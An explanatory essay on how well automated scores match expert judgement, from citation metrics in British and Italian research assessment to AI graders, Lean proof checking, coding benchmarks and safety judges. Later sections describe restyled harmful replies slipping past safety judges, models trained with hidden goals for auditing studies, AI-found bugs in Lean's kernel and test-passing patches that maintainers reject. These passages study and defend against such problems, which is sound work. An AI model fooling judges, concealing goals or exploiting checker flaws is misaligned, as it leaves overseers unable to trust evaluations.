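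The paper therefore favours measuring how far off the predictions were. The median absolute difference is the middle value of the gaps between departments' predicted and actual four-star shares, ignoring whether each gap is positive or negative. In Physics it was 2.8 percentage points, so half of the departments would have moved by less than that and half by more. For money, the paper expresses each gap as a percentage of the department's actual result.

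| Unit of assessment | Correlation by proportion | Median difference in four-star share (points) | Correlation by total | Median percentage difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 0.86 | 2.8 | 0.98 | 12% |
| Clinical Medicine | 0.86 | 2.9 | 0.98 | 15% |
| Public Health | 0.83 | 3.0 | 0.98 | 16% |
| Chemistry | 0.83 | 4.3 | 0.94 | 23% |
| Aeronautical and Mechanical Engineering | 0.39 | 4.1 | 0.98 | 30% |
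| Biological Sciences | 0.69 | 9.0 | 0.98 | 32% |
| Mathematical Sciences | 0.39 | 5.9 | 0.96 | 33% |
| Classics | 0.21 | 16.8 | 0.49 | 63% |

A high correlation can hide large differences for individual departments. In Biological Sciences, the indicator and panel totals correlated at 0.98, yet half of the departments would have gained or lost at least 32% of their four-star outputs under the indicators, along with a good deal of their funding.

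The median difference can also mislead. It was slightly smaller in aeronautical and mechanical engineering than in chemistry, although citations tracked the grades much better in chemistry. This is probably because the engineering departments had similar results, so a prediction close to the average could not be far wrong for any of them. The rule that never awards four stars has the same problem. A small error is impressive only if it is clearly smaller than the error from predicting the average for every department.

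### The missing human baseline

It is hard to say whether 2.8 points is a lot without knowing how far a second physics panel would have differed from the first. The 2015 analysis did not measure this, which was Traag and Waltman's other main complaint about it.

Nobody had given the same REF outputs to two panels, so the authors modelled what would happen if someone did. In the model, each publication has a true value that nobody can observe. The simulated panel's estimate is that value multiplied by a random error, and the publication gets four stars if the estimate passes a threshold. The authors estimated each department's typical value from its actual results, ran the simulated panel 1,000 times, and recorded how far its results differed from the real ones. They did this once with small errors and once with large errors, which varied as much as the true quality of the publications within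 a department.

In Physics, the gap between citations and the expert panel was 2.8 points. That is a little over one point more than the typical gap between simulated panels in the model with small errors, and less than one point more in the model with large errors. By this estimate, replacing the experts with citations would have changed the results only slightly more than replacing them with other experts. Public Health also came close to the simulated panels, but the difference was larger in Clinical Medicine.

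The weak point is that the authors chose the error sizes without measuring them. They acknowledged this and asked the funding bodies to collect real data in 2021. If actual panels are more consistent than the authors assumed, citations look worse by comparison.

According to a panel member's account in *Output Evaluation*, an output in the 2014 computing panel typically had one expert reader at best and two who were not experts in its area. An article on Wonkhe, a British higher education website, describes a study in which assessors found it harder to identify a four-star paper than a one-star paper. Human disagreement is therefore probably greatest at the boundary between three and four stars, where the most money is at stake. Traag and Waltman put the value of a four-star output at about £10,000 a year in 2017–18 and that of a three-star output at about £2,000.

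The model may also overstate the panels' reliability. It gives every publication a separate random error, so most errors cancel within a department. But real panel members influence one another. The chair of the education panel told Tymms and Higgins that members calibrated their judgements at the start and moderated them at the end. This reduces scatter between readers, but if a panel settles on a standard that favours one kind of research, or expects too much of famous universities, calibration spreads that error to every member. Two real panels might therefore disagree about whole departments more than two simulated ones.

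In physics, citations would have given the University of Oxford 22% fewer four-star outputs than the panel did, a bigger change than the model with small errors could explain. Aberystwyth University would have had 255% more. The physicists on the panel may have been swayed by reputation, or they may have recognised good work that few people had cited. Traag and Waltman pointed out that deciding between these explanations requires a third measure of quality that both sides trust.

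The agreement may also be partly circular. Physics, Clinical Medicine, Public Health, Chemistry and Economics were among the 11 units whose panels received citation data in 2014. If panel members consulted the counts before grading, the counts would match the grades better than they otherwise would. The paper uses this possibility to question the value of peer review, since reviewers who mostly echo the citations may add little. But the fields with the best case for replacement are then also those where the test was least independent. An independent test would have hidden the citation data from the experts.

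Traag and Waltman argued that in a few fields, low agreement between indicators and panels is not a good reason to keep peer review, but they did not recommend replacing the panels. In their view, anyone who wants to keep peer review in those fields should rely on other reasons, such as the concern that researchers would inflate their citation counts once funding depended on them.

### Two reviewers per article in Italy

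Italy had the data that Britain lacked. ANVUR, the agency responsible for its national assessment, used what it called a dual system. In the sciences, a formula used an article's citations and the standing of its journal. If the two agreed, as they did for most articles, the formula set the grade and nobody read the article. If they conflicted, the article went to reviewers. This could happen when a little-known journal had published a much-cited paper.

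To check whether the formula and peer review were interchangeable, ANVUR took random samples of about a tenth of the articles in its 2004–2010 and 2011–2014 exercises and had each article graded by the formula and by two reviewers. *Metrics and peer review agreement at the institutional level* (Traag, Malgarini and Sarlo, 2020) used the later sample, with 4,560 publications from 78 universities. Each reviewer had scored the work from 3 to 30.

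To make the comparison fair, they compared citations with the first reviewer, and then the second reviewer with the first. Comparing citations with the average of the two reviewers would have given citations an easier target than the reviewers had in each other, because an average contains less random error than a single opinion. Statistical tests for replacing human annotators use much the same idea of comparing the machine with another person.

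For single publications, the first reviewer's score typically differed by about 3 points from both the citation score and a second reviewer's score. For whole universities the gaps were smaller, and citations were generally about as close to the first set of reviewers as the second set was. Physics was the clearest exception, with a typical gap of 1.9 points for citations and 1.0 for the second set of reviewers. Physics therefore looked like the field where citations could least replace reviewers in Italy, where the baseline was observed, although it had looked the most replaceable in Britain, where the baseline was modelled. The two studies used different grades and citation measures, which may explain some of this contrast, but it is still a good reason not to rely on the model.

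Traag and colleagues, two of whom disclosed that they worked for ANVUR, noted that one reviewer is a low standard, because most assessments use several and several would agree better. The sample was also small, with fewer than 60 publications per university across all fields, so chance plays a large part in both comparisons. With ten times as many publications, as in the full exercise, random differences between the reviewers would shrink by about two-thirds, but any systematic difference between citations and reviewers would not. Citations could therefore do as well as a second reviewer in a small sample but worse in a large one.

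ANVUR had described the agreement in its first experiment as "more than adequate". Baccini and De Nicolao thought this plainly wrong. Outside economics and statistics, kappa ranged from 0.09 to 0.42, depending on the field and on how much credit near misses received. In economics and statistics it was 0.54, but the organisers had changed the procedure for that field. The formula graded an article by its journal alone, and the reviewers received the list of journal rankings, so they could look up the grade that ANVUR would compare with their own. Panel members then settled the final grade for at least 326 of the 590 articles.

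After ANVUR released the raw data, Baccini, Barabesi and De Nicolao (2020), in *On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review*, recalculated both experiments. Kappa between the formula and the reviewers' combined grade was 0.34 in the first and 0.26 in the second. Between the two reviewers it was 0.27 and 0.24. The formula's values were higher, but it was compared with a combined grade, an easier target that Traag and colleagues avoided. It is safer to conclude only that agreement was low in both comparisons.

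Baccini and colleagues also found that ANVUR had left out the articles that the formula could not grade, about 1,600 in the first sample and 1,100 in the second. Reviewers agreed with each other less on these articles, which suggests that they were harder to judge. The second experiment also lost 503 articles because reviewers did not grade them. Counting all the omitted articles as cases without agreement lowered the kappa between formula and reviewers to 0.23 and 0.21. Leaving out articles that the formula never decided in practice may be reasonable, but the result then describes only the easier part of the assessment.

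Their most serious objection was that combining reviewers' grades with the formula's biased the averages for whole research areas. Reviewers gave lower grades on average than the formula did, and the share of articles that went to reviewers ranged from 0.9% in one area to 26.5% in another. An area with more articles sent to reviewers would therefore get a lower average even if its research was just as good. Because these errors are all in the same direction, adding up more articles does not remove them.

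### When errors cancel

The two sides agree on more than the tone of their dispute suggests. Traag and Waltman did not think that citations should decide the grade of a single article, and Baccini and colleagues accepted that random errors can cancel out in a total. They were discussing different decisions. The REF needs a result for each department, so a test on departments is appropriate. The Italian formula graded articles one at a time and mixed its grades with reviewers' grades, so its designers had to show that the two kinds of grade were interchangeable for single articles, or at least that neither was systematically higher.

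Indicators therefore need to be tested at the same level as the decisions they will inform. Evidence that citation scores work for physics departments would not support using them to decide which physicist to promote, because a single candidate has too few papers for the errors to cancel out.

The same distinction applies to AI systems. Suppose a developer uses a model judge to find out which of two chatbot versions gives better answers to 10,000 questions. The judge can be wrong about many of the answers and still pick the better version. But if the developer uses the same judge to block dangerous replies one by one, every mistake matters, because wrongly blocking a harmless reply doesn't make up for letting a harmful one through.

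Even for totals, errors cancel only if the cases do not share them. Averaging over more cases reduces random error, by the square root of the number of cases, but does not reduce shared error. Suppose two chatbots are equally good but one writes longer answers, and the judge is slightly biased towards length, choosing the longer answer 55% of the time. After 100 comparisons the score would be about 55 to 45, which could easily be luck. After 10,000 it would be about 5,500 to 4,500, a gap too large to be luck, and the developer would be confident, wrongly, that one chatbot is better.

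A shared error of this kind may show up when the results are split into groups that it would affect differently, but collecting more cases cannot reveal it. In the British data, the 41-citation rule got the national total almost exactly right, but the breakdown by field exposed its errors.

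## What happened when research assessment tried AI scoring?

*The Metric Tide* objected to citation counts partly because they use none of an article's content. Software has since weakened that objection. By 2022 the funding bodies could test a program that used an article's title and abstract as well as its citations, and by 2024 a researcher could get a REF grade with written reasons from a chatbot.

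### Predicting the grades of REF 2021

In *Can REF output quality scores be assigned by AI?*, Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022) used the provisional grades of 148,977 journal articles from REF 2021. They merged unclassified, one-star and two-star work into one grade, because few articles fell into the bottom two and none of the three earns funding. The program therefore chose among three grades.

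The scoring system was machine-learning software, not a language model. It used about 1,000 properties of each article, including citations adjusted for field and year, the journal's name and citation rate, the authors' track records, and words and short phrases from the title, abstract and keywords. In each field, it learned patterns linking these properties to the panel's grades for half of the articles, then predicted the grades of the other half. The team also tried information from the full text, but many articles had no freely available copy and accuracy did not improve. They left out articles from 2019 and 2020 because these had weaker citation data.

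In the eight most predictable fields, which included clinical medicine, physics, chemistry and economics, the best methods matched the panel's grade for 65% to 72% of articles. Guessing three stars ("internationally excellent") every time would have been right for 43% of all REF 2021 outputs, going by the figures in Times Higher Education's *Funders mull robot reviewers for Research Excellence Framework*, though the share varies by field. In the arts and humanities, the program improved on the guessing baseline by less than 10%, and in the worst case not at all.

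Thelwall and colleagues also found a rough human baseline, which the 2015 analysis had lacked. When authors at different universities submitted the same article to the same panel, the panel sometimes graded the copies separately, and the grades agreed about 86% of the time. This figure may be slightly high, since a panel member could have recognised the article. Agreement fell to about 54% across different panels, which the team attributed to the fields' different criteria. A program trained on the physics panel's grades therefore learns physicists' standards, and work that crosses fields may have no single expert standard.

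The text was useful mainly because its wording helped the software detect an article's journal, and so whether the journal was prestigious. In some fields, the software may also have recognised the names of respected methods, such as randomised controlled trials, and signs of qualitative work, which tended to get low grades. It could not judge whether a finding was important or whether the details of a method were sound. REF panels are instructed to ignore journal impact factors, so the software was partly reproducing their grades from evidence they were not supposed to use. The journal was also an unreliable guide to an article's grade, since no journal with more than 50 submitted articles received the same grade for all of them.

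### Dividing the work between panel and program

The team compared several ways of using the predictions.

| Approach | What the panel would do | Articles it would not need to grade |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a fixed share | Grade the latest two years and a random half of the older articles | 12,639 |
| Predict only confident cases | As above, then also grade articles the program cannot predict with over 85% accuracy | 2,879 |
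| Train in stages | Grade a tenth, then repeatedly grade the articles the program is least sure of, until accuracy on the rest passes 85% | 3,688 |
| Inform the panel | Grade everything, consulting predictions where useful | None |

Predicting scores for a fixed share of articles would have saved the most time, but it would have moved too much money. A small submission's score could change by up to 25% on the predicted articles alone, or by up to 8% once the panel's own grades were included. Thelwall and colleagues called such shifts "much too large to be acceptable". Predicted and actual totals for institutions correlated at up to 0.998, but, as with the citation data, this largely reflected size.

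Smaller and lower-scoring submissions tended to gain from AI scoring. A likely reason is that a program with limited information predicts scores close to the average, which raises weak departments and lowers strong ones. But in the most predictable fields, the program distorted large institutions' results less than the panel would have by grading half the articles and doubling the scores. Anyone who wants to reduce reading by sampling should make the same comparison.

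Training in stages was much more accurate, but the panels would have had to work in up to nine rounds to reduce the number of articles they read by only about one in 40. Times Higher Education reported that panellists' time accounted for £19 million of the £246 million cost of REF 2014. Even if panellists had spent all of that time reading articles, the saving would have been less than £500,000.

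Some kinds of article were also easier to predict than others. A typical confident four-star prediction was for a highly cited article that used a well-regarded method and was published in a leading journal by a large, successful team. An uncited article by one new author in an obscure journal was at the other end of the scale. If the program alone graded such articles, researchers would have a reason to collect the signs of prestige that led to high scores. The team expected this incentive to be moderate if the program graded a fixed share of articles and mild in the other arrangements. This concern falls under *The Metric Tide*'s principle of reflexivity, and it would remain even if the predictions were accurate.

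Informing the panel raised the fewest problems, and the team thought it would probably make grades more accurate, for instance by breaking ties. It still advised against this use until it had been pilot tested. One drawback was that predictions based partly on journals would undermine the effort to stop academics judging work by where it appears.

The objection that AI scoring lacks transparency also applies partly to human review in the REF. The most powerful programs are opaque, but REF panels do not explain individual grades either, and universities never learn who gave them. Thelwall and colleagues noted that an opaque program would replace one hidden process with another, although academics may trust experts more to be fair.

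### Asking a language model for a grade

An evaluator can give a language model the REF's published criteria and an article, and ask for a score, without first training the model on thousands of REF grades. Thelwall (2024), in *Can ChatGPT evaluate research quality?*, did this with ChatGPT-4 for 51 articles that Thelwall had written and graded. The model's summaries and justifications were plausible and matched the REF's criteria, but a model can write equally fluent reasons for a wrong grade.

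Few suitable grades are available for larger tests. Some conferences publish their reviewers' scores, but those may be in a model's training data. The REF keeps its grades for single articles secret, which keeps them out of training data but also makes them unavailable to most researchers. Many studies therefore use the average grade of the submitting department as a proxy for each article's grade.

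*Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) used this proxy for 96,800 articles from REF 2021, with five runs of a small model, ChatGPT 4o-mini. The model may give an article a 3 on one run and a 4 on the next, so averaging the runs ranks articles more finely than a single run does. A cheaper method uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible scores before it outputs one. If three stars has a probability of 60% and four stars 40%, the weighted score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4, or 3.4. Scores calculated this way matched the proxy slightly better than the ordinary ones. Prompting the model to write out its own table of probabilities made the match substantially worse.

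The correlations are low. *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (2025) reports average rank correlations with the departmental grades of 0.285 for ChatGPT 4o, 0.252 for 4o-mini and 0.239 for Gemma 3, a Google model that users can run on their own computers. Still, 4o-mini's scores correlated positively with the grades in every field, including the arts and humanities, where the 2022 program had been nearly useless.

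*Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* treats these figures as underestimates, because the proxy gives a department's best and worst articles the same grade. That is probably right if the model is recognising good articles, but the proxy can also overstate a model's ability. Suppose highly rated departments can afford large trials and poorly rated ones mostly run small surveys. A model that preferred large trials would match the departmental averages even if it couldn't tell a good trial from a bad one. Only grades for individual articles can show whether a model is recognising good articles or just features that are common in highly rated departments.

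The models also differed in their average scores, with ChatGPT 4o giving 3.22 stars and Gemma 3 giving 2.66, although they ranked articles about equally well. The REF funding formula that Thelwall and colleagues used in 2022 pays four times as much for four stars as for three, and nothing for two, so a difference of half a star would have a large effect on funding. In its summary of this research, *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (2025) advises against using the predicted scores but treats the rankings based on them as informative.

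Bigger models have not clearly solved the problem. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025) compared models on 500 articles in each of six health and life science fields. Medium-sized models did about as well as the large commercial ones, and models designed to reason before answering had no clear advantage. The information given to the models, or the grades used to check their scores, may partly limit how well they do. All of these models are now well behind the best ones, and newer models may do better.

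*Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) came closer to how a university might use such scores by comparing models' scores with experts' grades from a department's own review. It focused on rank because a department submits only its best articles and needs to identify them. Only Google's Gemini received articles as PDF files, since ChatGPT's programming interface did not accept documents automatically. Readers of such studies should check what the model was given before drawing conclusions about whether it can assess a paper.

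### What universities were already doing

Universities had begun to use the models while researchers were testing them. The REF-AI study, which Watermeyer led at Bristol, collected evidence in mid-2025. According to the Academy of Social Sciences' *Has generative AI already transformed research assessment*, the REF-AI team visited 16 institutions, held focus groups with more than 200 people responsible for REF work, interviewed 32 senior managers and REF leads, and ran a national online survey that drew about 400 responses.

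Some universities used AI to gather evidence of research impact and help write the case studies. Others were building their own tools, and some had AI review and score research. According to the University of Bristol, Watermeyer described the tools as "widely – if currently, quietly – used". Sixteen visits cannot show how common these uses are across the country.

Times Higher Education's *Most academics strongly opposed to using AI in REF 2029* reports that two-thirds of survey respondents strongly disagreed with universities using AI to help assess their own outputs, and three-quarters strongly disagreed with REF panels using it to assess outputs. The most popular use, helping to develop impact case studies, had only 23% support. Opposition was concentrated in the arts, humanities and social sciences, and among people who did not use the tools. People with strong views may have been more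 likely to answer an online survey, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

Some of the pro vice-chancellors, who are the senior managers running university research, were very positive about AI and considered its use inevitable. Others doubted that the tools were reliable enough to replace existing methods. Some universities are now in an uncomfortable position because their managers are experimenting with AI on research whose authors mostly object to its use.

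The study recommended that every university publish a policy on generative AI, train the relevant staff and manage the security risks. It also called for a national governance framework and suggested a shared AI platform, so that richer universities would not have better tools than poorer ones. Focus groups agreed that human oversight should stay central. Before the results came out, the study's leaders warned in HEPI's *Pause for REFlection* against handing the work over entirely to a few dominant technology companies.

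In *Before we automate REF there are three issues*, Gadd and Parsons objected that the study had paid too little attention to established principles of responsible assessment. Elizabeth Gadd had co-written the 2022 review of *The Metric Tide*. The two argued that any use of AI in the REF should reflect what the research community values, not just what the technology can do.

AI scoring could bring metrics back without panels noticing. A panel barred from consulting journal rankings could receive a grade from a program that relied on them, as the 2022 program did. That program's designers could list its inputs, but a language model may have learned from its training data which journals and authors people admire, and leaving the journal's name out of the prompt would not remove that information. Evaluators could check for this by giving the model the same article under different author and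 journal names, or by testing it on work too new for its training data to include any discussion of it.

### The rules for REF 2029

The final guidance of November 2026 formally bars panellists from uploading submitted content to an AI tool or using AI to generate judgements of quality, as Salmon (2026) reports in *An emerging consensus on the need to do the next REF differently?*. AI may still help with the internal administration of the exercise. Wonkhe's David Kernohan has described experiments by two consultancies, Technopolis and Science-Metrix, with tools for jobs such as sorting outputs and allocating them to reviewers. These tools could still affect grades, because an article on the border of two specialisms may get a different grade depending on who reviews it.

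The ban on AI judgements covers panellists. Universities set their own policies for REF preparation, and these differ. The University of Liverpool's *Assessment, REF and KEF preparation* allows AI for editorial drafting and for modelling possible submissions, but leaves all decisions about quality and selection to the university's REF groups. LSE's *Use of AI in REF preparations* permits AI for early tasks, such as finding eligible outputs and drafting case studies, but requires substantive human work on whatever the AI produces.

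The early stages matter because panels see only what universities submit. If a university used a model to choose its submission, the panel would never see the articles that were screened out, and nobody would have broken the panel rules. Some research funders handle triage more carefully. *Evaluating research quality with large language models* describes one that uses language models to pick out apparently weak biomedical grant proposals, which experts then consider for rejection.

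Salmon reports that James Wilsdon, who chaired *The Metric Tide* and is the person most closely associated with "support, not supplant", suggested in December 2026 that the ban would become increasingly difficult to sustain. Watermeyer agreed. Wilsdon now works at the Research on Research Institute, whose handbook for research funders on using AI responsibly, *Funding by Algorithm*, includes the British grading experiment among its case studies.

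Catriona Firth of Research England thought the main obstacle might be social. By Salmon's account, Firth accepted that the best models were improving rapidly at evaluating research, but said that any new method must be robust and "also widely perceived to be robust". *The Metric Tide* also made the community's trust a condition for reducing peer review. The survey evidence suggests that AI scoring is far from meeting that condition.

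The ban does help anyone who wants to test AI scoring. If panellists obey the 2029 rules, their grades will be independent of AI scores, whereas some panels in 2014 had already seen the citation data. The funding bodies could then let researchers run models on the same articles and compare the results while the grades still exist, as they did after REF 2021.

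## How well do automated scorers of AI systems match human experts?

Evaluators of AI systems have already compared automated scorers with human experts, as REF 2029 may allow for research assessment. A proof checker is more reliable than any human reader, while models that judge research ideas do little better than chance. A scorer's reliability depends mostly on how directly it can check the quality that people care about.

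### Checking a proof that nobody can read

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A mathematician reading ten pages a day would need about a century of working days to finish them. Alpöge published the proof only as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In theory people could do this by hand, but it takes so many steps that they generally use software.

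A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they had established:

- The formal statement in Mathlib is a correct version of the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same exported file.
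- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. The community put the statement alone in a separate file, and two independent programs compared it with the theorem that Alpöge's code proves.
- The reasoning is valid. Several checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, went through the exported proof. The export could not run any malicious code hidden in the original.

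Only the first of these needs a mathematician's judgement, and people had already supplied it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* sixteen months before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

Other computer-checked results need more care. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, saying that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so the statement is false when a, b and c are all zero. A mathematician who knows Lean would notice this quickly. But the company Axiom has announced a formal proof of a much longer statement, the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem of algebra.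 Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

Sometimes the Lean code released with a paper proves something other than the paper's main result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many with Lean code. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them (13%), the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper's main result was a conjecture open since 1960, but the code proved a corollary. A reader who took "checked in Lean" to cover the whole paper would have been wrong, even though the checker made no mistake.

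The checker can also be faulty. Lean relies on a small program called the kernel, which must approve every proof. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that people found very few serious bugs in the kernel for many years, and then AI models became good at finding them. After a spike of discoveries in 2026, Breitner built a checker that is formally proven never to accept a false proof. The community used it on the Riemann proof the same month. Breitner had not seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being told to, but wanted to rule it out.

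A Lean certificate establishes most of what a REF panel would mean by the rigour of a proof, but provides no information about its originality or significance. Torres notes that the checks establish that the code proves the statement but do not explain the proof. Expert readers have agreed to let a program replace them for this one criterion because they can verify the checker much more easily than they could verify 250,000 pages.

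### Code that passes its tests

Programmers also have automatic checks, but theirs cover less. A test runs code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard measure of AI coding, contains 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model solves a problem if its patch (its proposed change to the code) passes the tests. The maintainers of these projects, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether other people can read and extend the code.

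METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, has compared these two standards twice. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects. Its code passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then read 15 of the patches, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four passing patches did not include adequate tests, three had poor documentation, and one did not properly solve the problem. METR estimated that passing patches would still need an average of 26 minutes of human work each. The sample was tiny and the reviewers were not maintainers, so the study is better evidence of which kinds of faults the tests miss than of how often they miss them.

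In the second comparison, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 tasks. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. Maintainers would have merged only about half of the patches that passed, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. On average, the models' success rates were 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the tests.

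To make the adjustment, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, so METR divided every model's approval rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches approved would score 50%. The adjustment narrowed the gap from 35 points to 24. It corrects for maintainers who reject good work, but not for those who approve patches a colleague would have refused, so the true gap could be larger than 24 points.

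The tests were much more reliable when a patch failed. Maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 of the tasks and found a valid patch for only one. The sample is small, but it suggests that a project could use the tests for triage, discarding patches that fail and having people review only those that pass. This works here because nearly all of the tests' errors are invalid patches that passed.

Errors in one direction are a bigger problem when someone uses the tests to compare models. METR found that GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models. The tests did not measure code quality, so their scores overstated GPT-5's performance relative to those models.

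All five models are now old, and METR noted that they had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer can revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, found that projects accept agents' patches when the agents respond to reviewers and converge on what they want, so a maintainer's approval partly reflects the exchange as well as the code. Newer models still fall short of human standards in some settings. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, although two of them had the highest scores on its general index of AI capabilities.

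### Writing the maintainers' standard into the score

The coding company Cognition has tried to make an automated score resemble a maintainer's review. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and defined what they would accept. The scorer combines tests with a rubric of weighted criteria, such as style and whether the patch changes more than it should. Some criteria are blocking, meaning that a maintainer would refuse any patch that failed one, and such a patch scores zero.

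Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43% more blocking criteria and requires larger changes. It also gives more weight to thoroughness, such as fixing a bug both where the user reported it and in a parallel part of the code. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Fable 5.2.

The stricter criteria also changed the order of the models. SWE-2 fell from third of eight on the previous version, with 50.0%, to sixth on the new one, with 23.9%. Gemini 4 Argon fell from 47.5% to 26.3%, while Opus 5.5 lost only nine percentage points. Both versions were based on maintainers' criteria and came out a few months apart, but someone using them to choose a coding model would see different rankings.

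Lu and colleagues report that the original FrontierCode wrongly accepted 81% fewer solutions than SWE-Bench Pro, a rival benchmark. A more direct test of agreement with human experts would have maintainers judge the same patches without seeing the scores, then count how often they agreed with the scorer. That test would also need a human baseline, since METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the patches their own projects had accepted.

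### Harmful replies and refusals

Evaluators ask people to label a sample of chatbot replies for harmfulness, then measure how well a classifier or model judge reproduces the labels. They rely on human labels because no set of tests can establish whether a reply is harmful.

The best-known evidence in favour of model judges comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), in which people and GPT-4 compared the general quality of chatbots' answers to 80 questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human judge 85% of the time, while two human judges agreed with each other 81% of the time. On these questions, GPT-4 was as good a substitute for one person as another person was. The study also found that model judges were influenced by the order of the answers and tended to prefer longer ones.

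Judges may also favour text like their own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models could often tell their own summaries from other writers', and that training them to recognise their own summaries better strengthened their preference for them. A developer that uses its own model to compare its products with a competitor's may therefore get biased results. It can check by repeating the comparison with judges from several companies and seeing whether each favours its own company's products.

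Safety judges are also sensitive to style. Eiras and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing the style of harmful replies while keeping them harmful could raise the share a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. When they altered the replies deliberately to deceive the judges, some judges rated every harmful reply as safe.

Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's 10,000 replies are harmful, and a classifier catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags 198 (2%) of the harmless replies. Fewer than one in three flagged replies are then harmful, so a person still needs to read them before anyone acts. If users start requesting answers in a different style and the miss rate rises by 24 percentage points, the number of harmful replies that get through rises from 10 to 34. The classifier's published agreement with human labels would not reflect this increase, because the original labelled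 sample included no replies in the new style.

Refusals are also hard to score. A model may apologise, call the request dangerous and then give most of the instructions anyway, or it may answer willingly but supply nothing useful. A judge that relies on tone will get both cases wrong, and so will a person who reads only the first paragraph. The experiments described here used models from 2023 to 2025, and current judges may be harder to mislead. The same test works on any model: change only the style of an answer and check whether the verdict changes.

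### Automated audits

Anthropic's Petri and Bloom, both released in late 2025, are open-source tools for automated audits. Petri explores many kinds of behaviour from short written instructions, while Bloom measures how often one specified behaviour occurs. To test Bloom's scoring, Anthropic's researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 model judges. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.75. Both correlations are much stronger than those citation counts achieved for single articles in the REF. But with only 40 transcripts, the true value for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.92, and a correlation does not show whether a judge is too lenient overall.

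Missed faults are harder to count, because nobody has a full list of what is wrong with a real model, so researchers plant faults themselves. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an AI agent a model they had trained to pursue a hidden goal. The agent identified the goal in 13% of its attempts. The rate rose to 42% when a second agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations. A different agent, which looked broadly for strange behaviour, found seven of ten planted quirks.

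In an earlier study, three of four teams of human auditors found the same hidden goal in a model (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*). The fourth team could only converse with the model, while the others could also inspect its training data and internal workings. Four teams are too few for a reliable success rate, and a team of researchers working for days costs more than one run of a program. Still, when a single run usually misses a fault known to be there, an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no faults. Real faults may also differ from the ones researchers think to plant.

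### Judging research ideas

Deciding which research to pursue is the AI task most like the work of a REF panel. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They first scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

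The test uses 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. To estimate how well other experts would do, Baig and colleagues took scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the first researcher. These scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. A more usual measure, restricted to pairs where one other researcher scored both proposals, gave 83% but covered only 50 pairs.

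Guessing would be right half the time. The models were right about 41% to 60% of the time, and Anthropic's Fable 5 did best. After a correction for chance like the one in kappa, Fable 5 scores 0.20 and the experts score 0.54. The margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points, so even Fable 5 is only narrowly better than chance, and the order of the other models means little. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The newer models still did worse than the experts, although they had improved at many other tasks.

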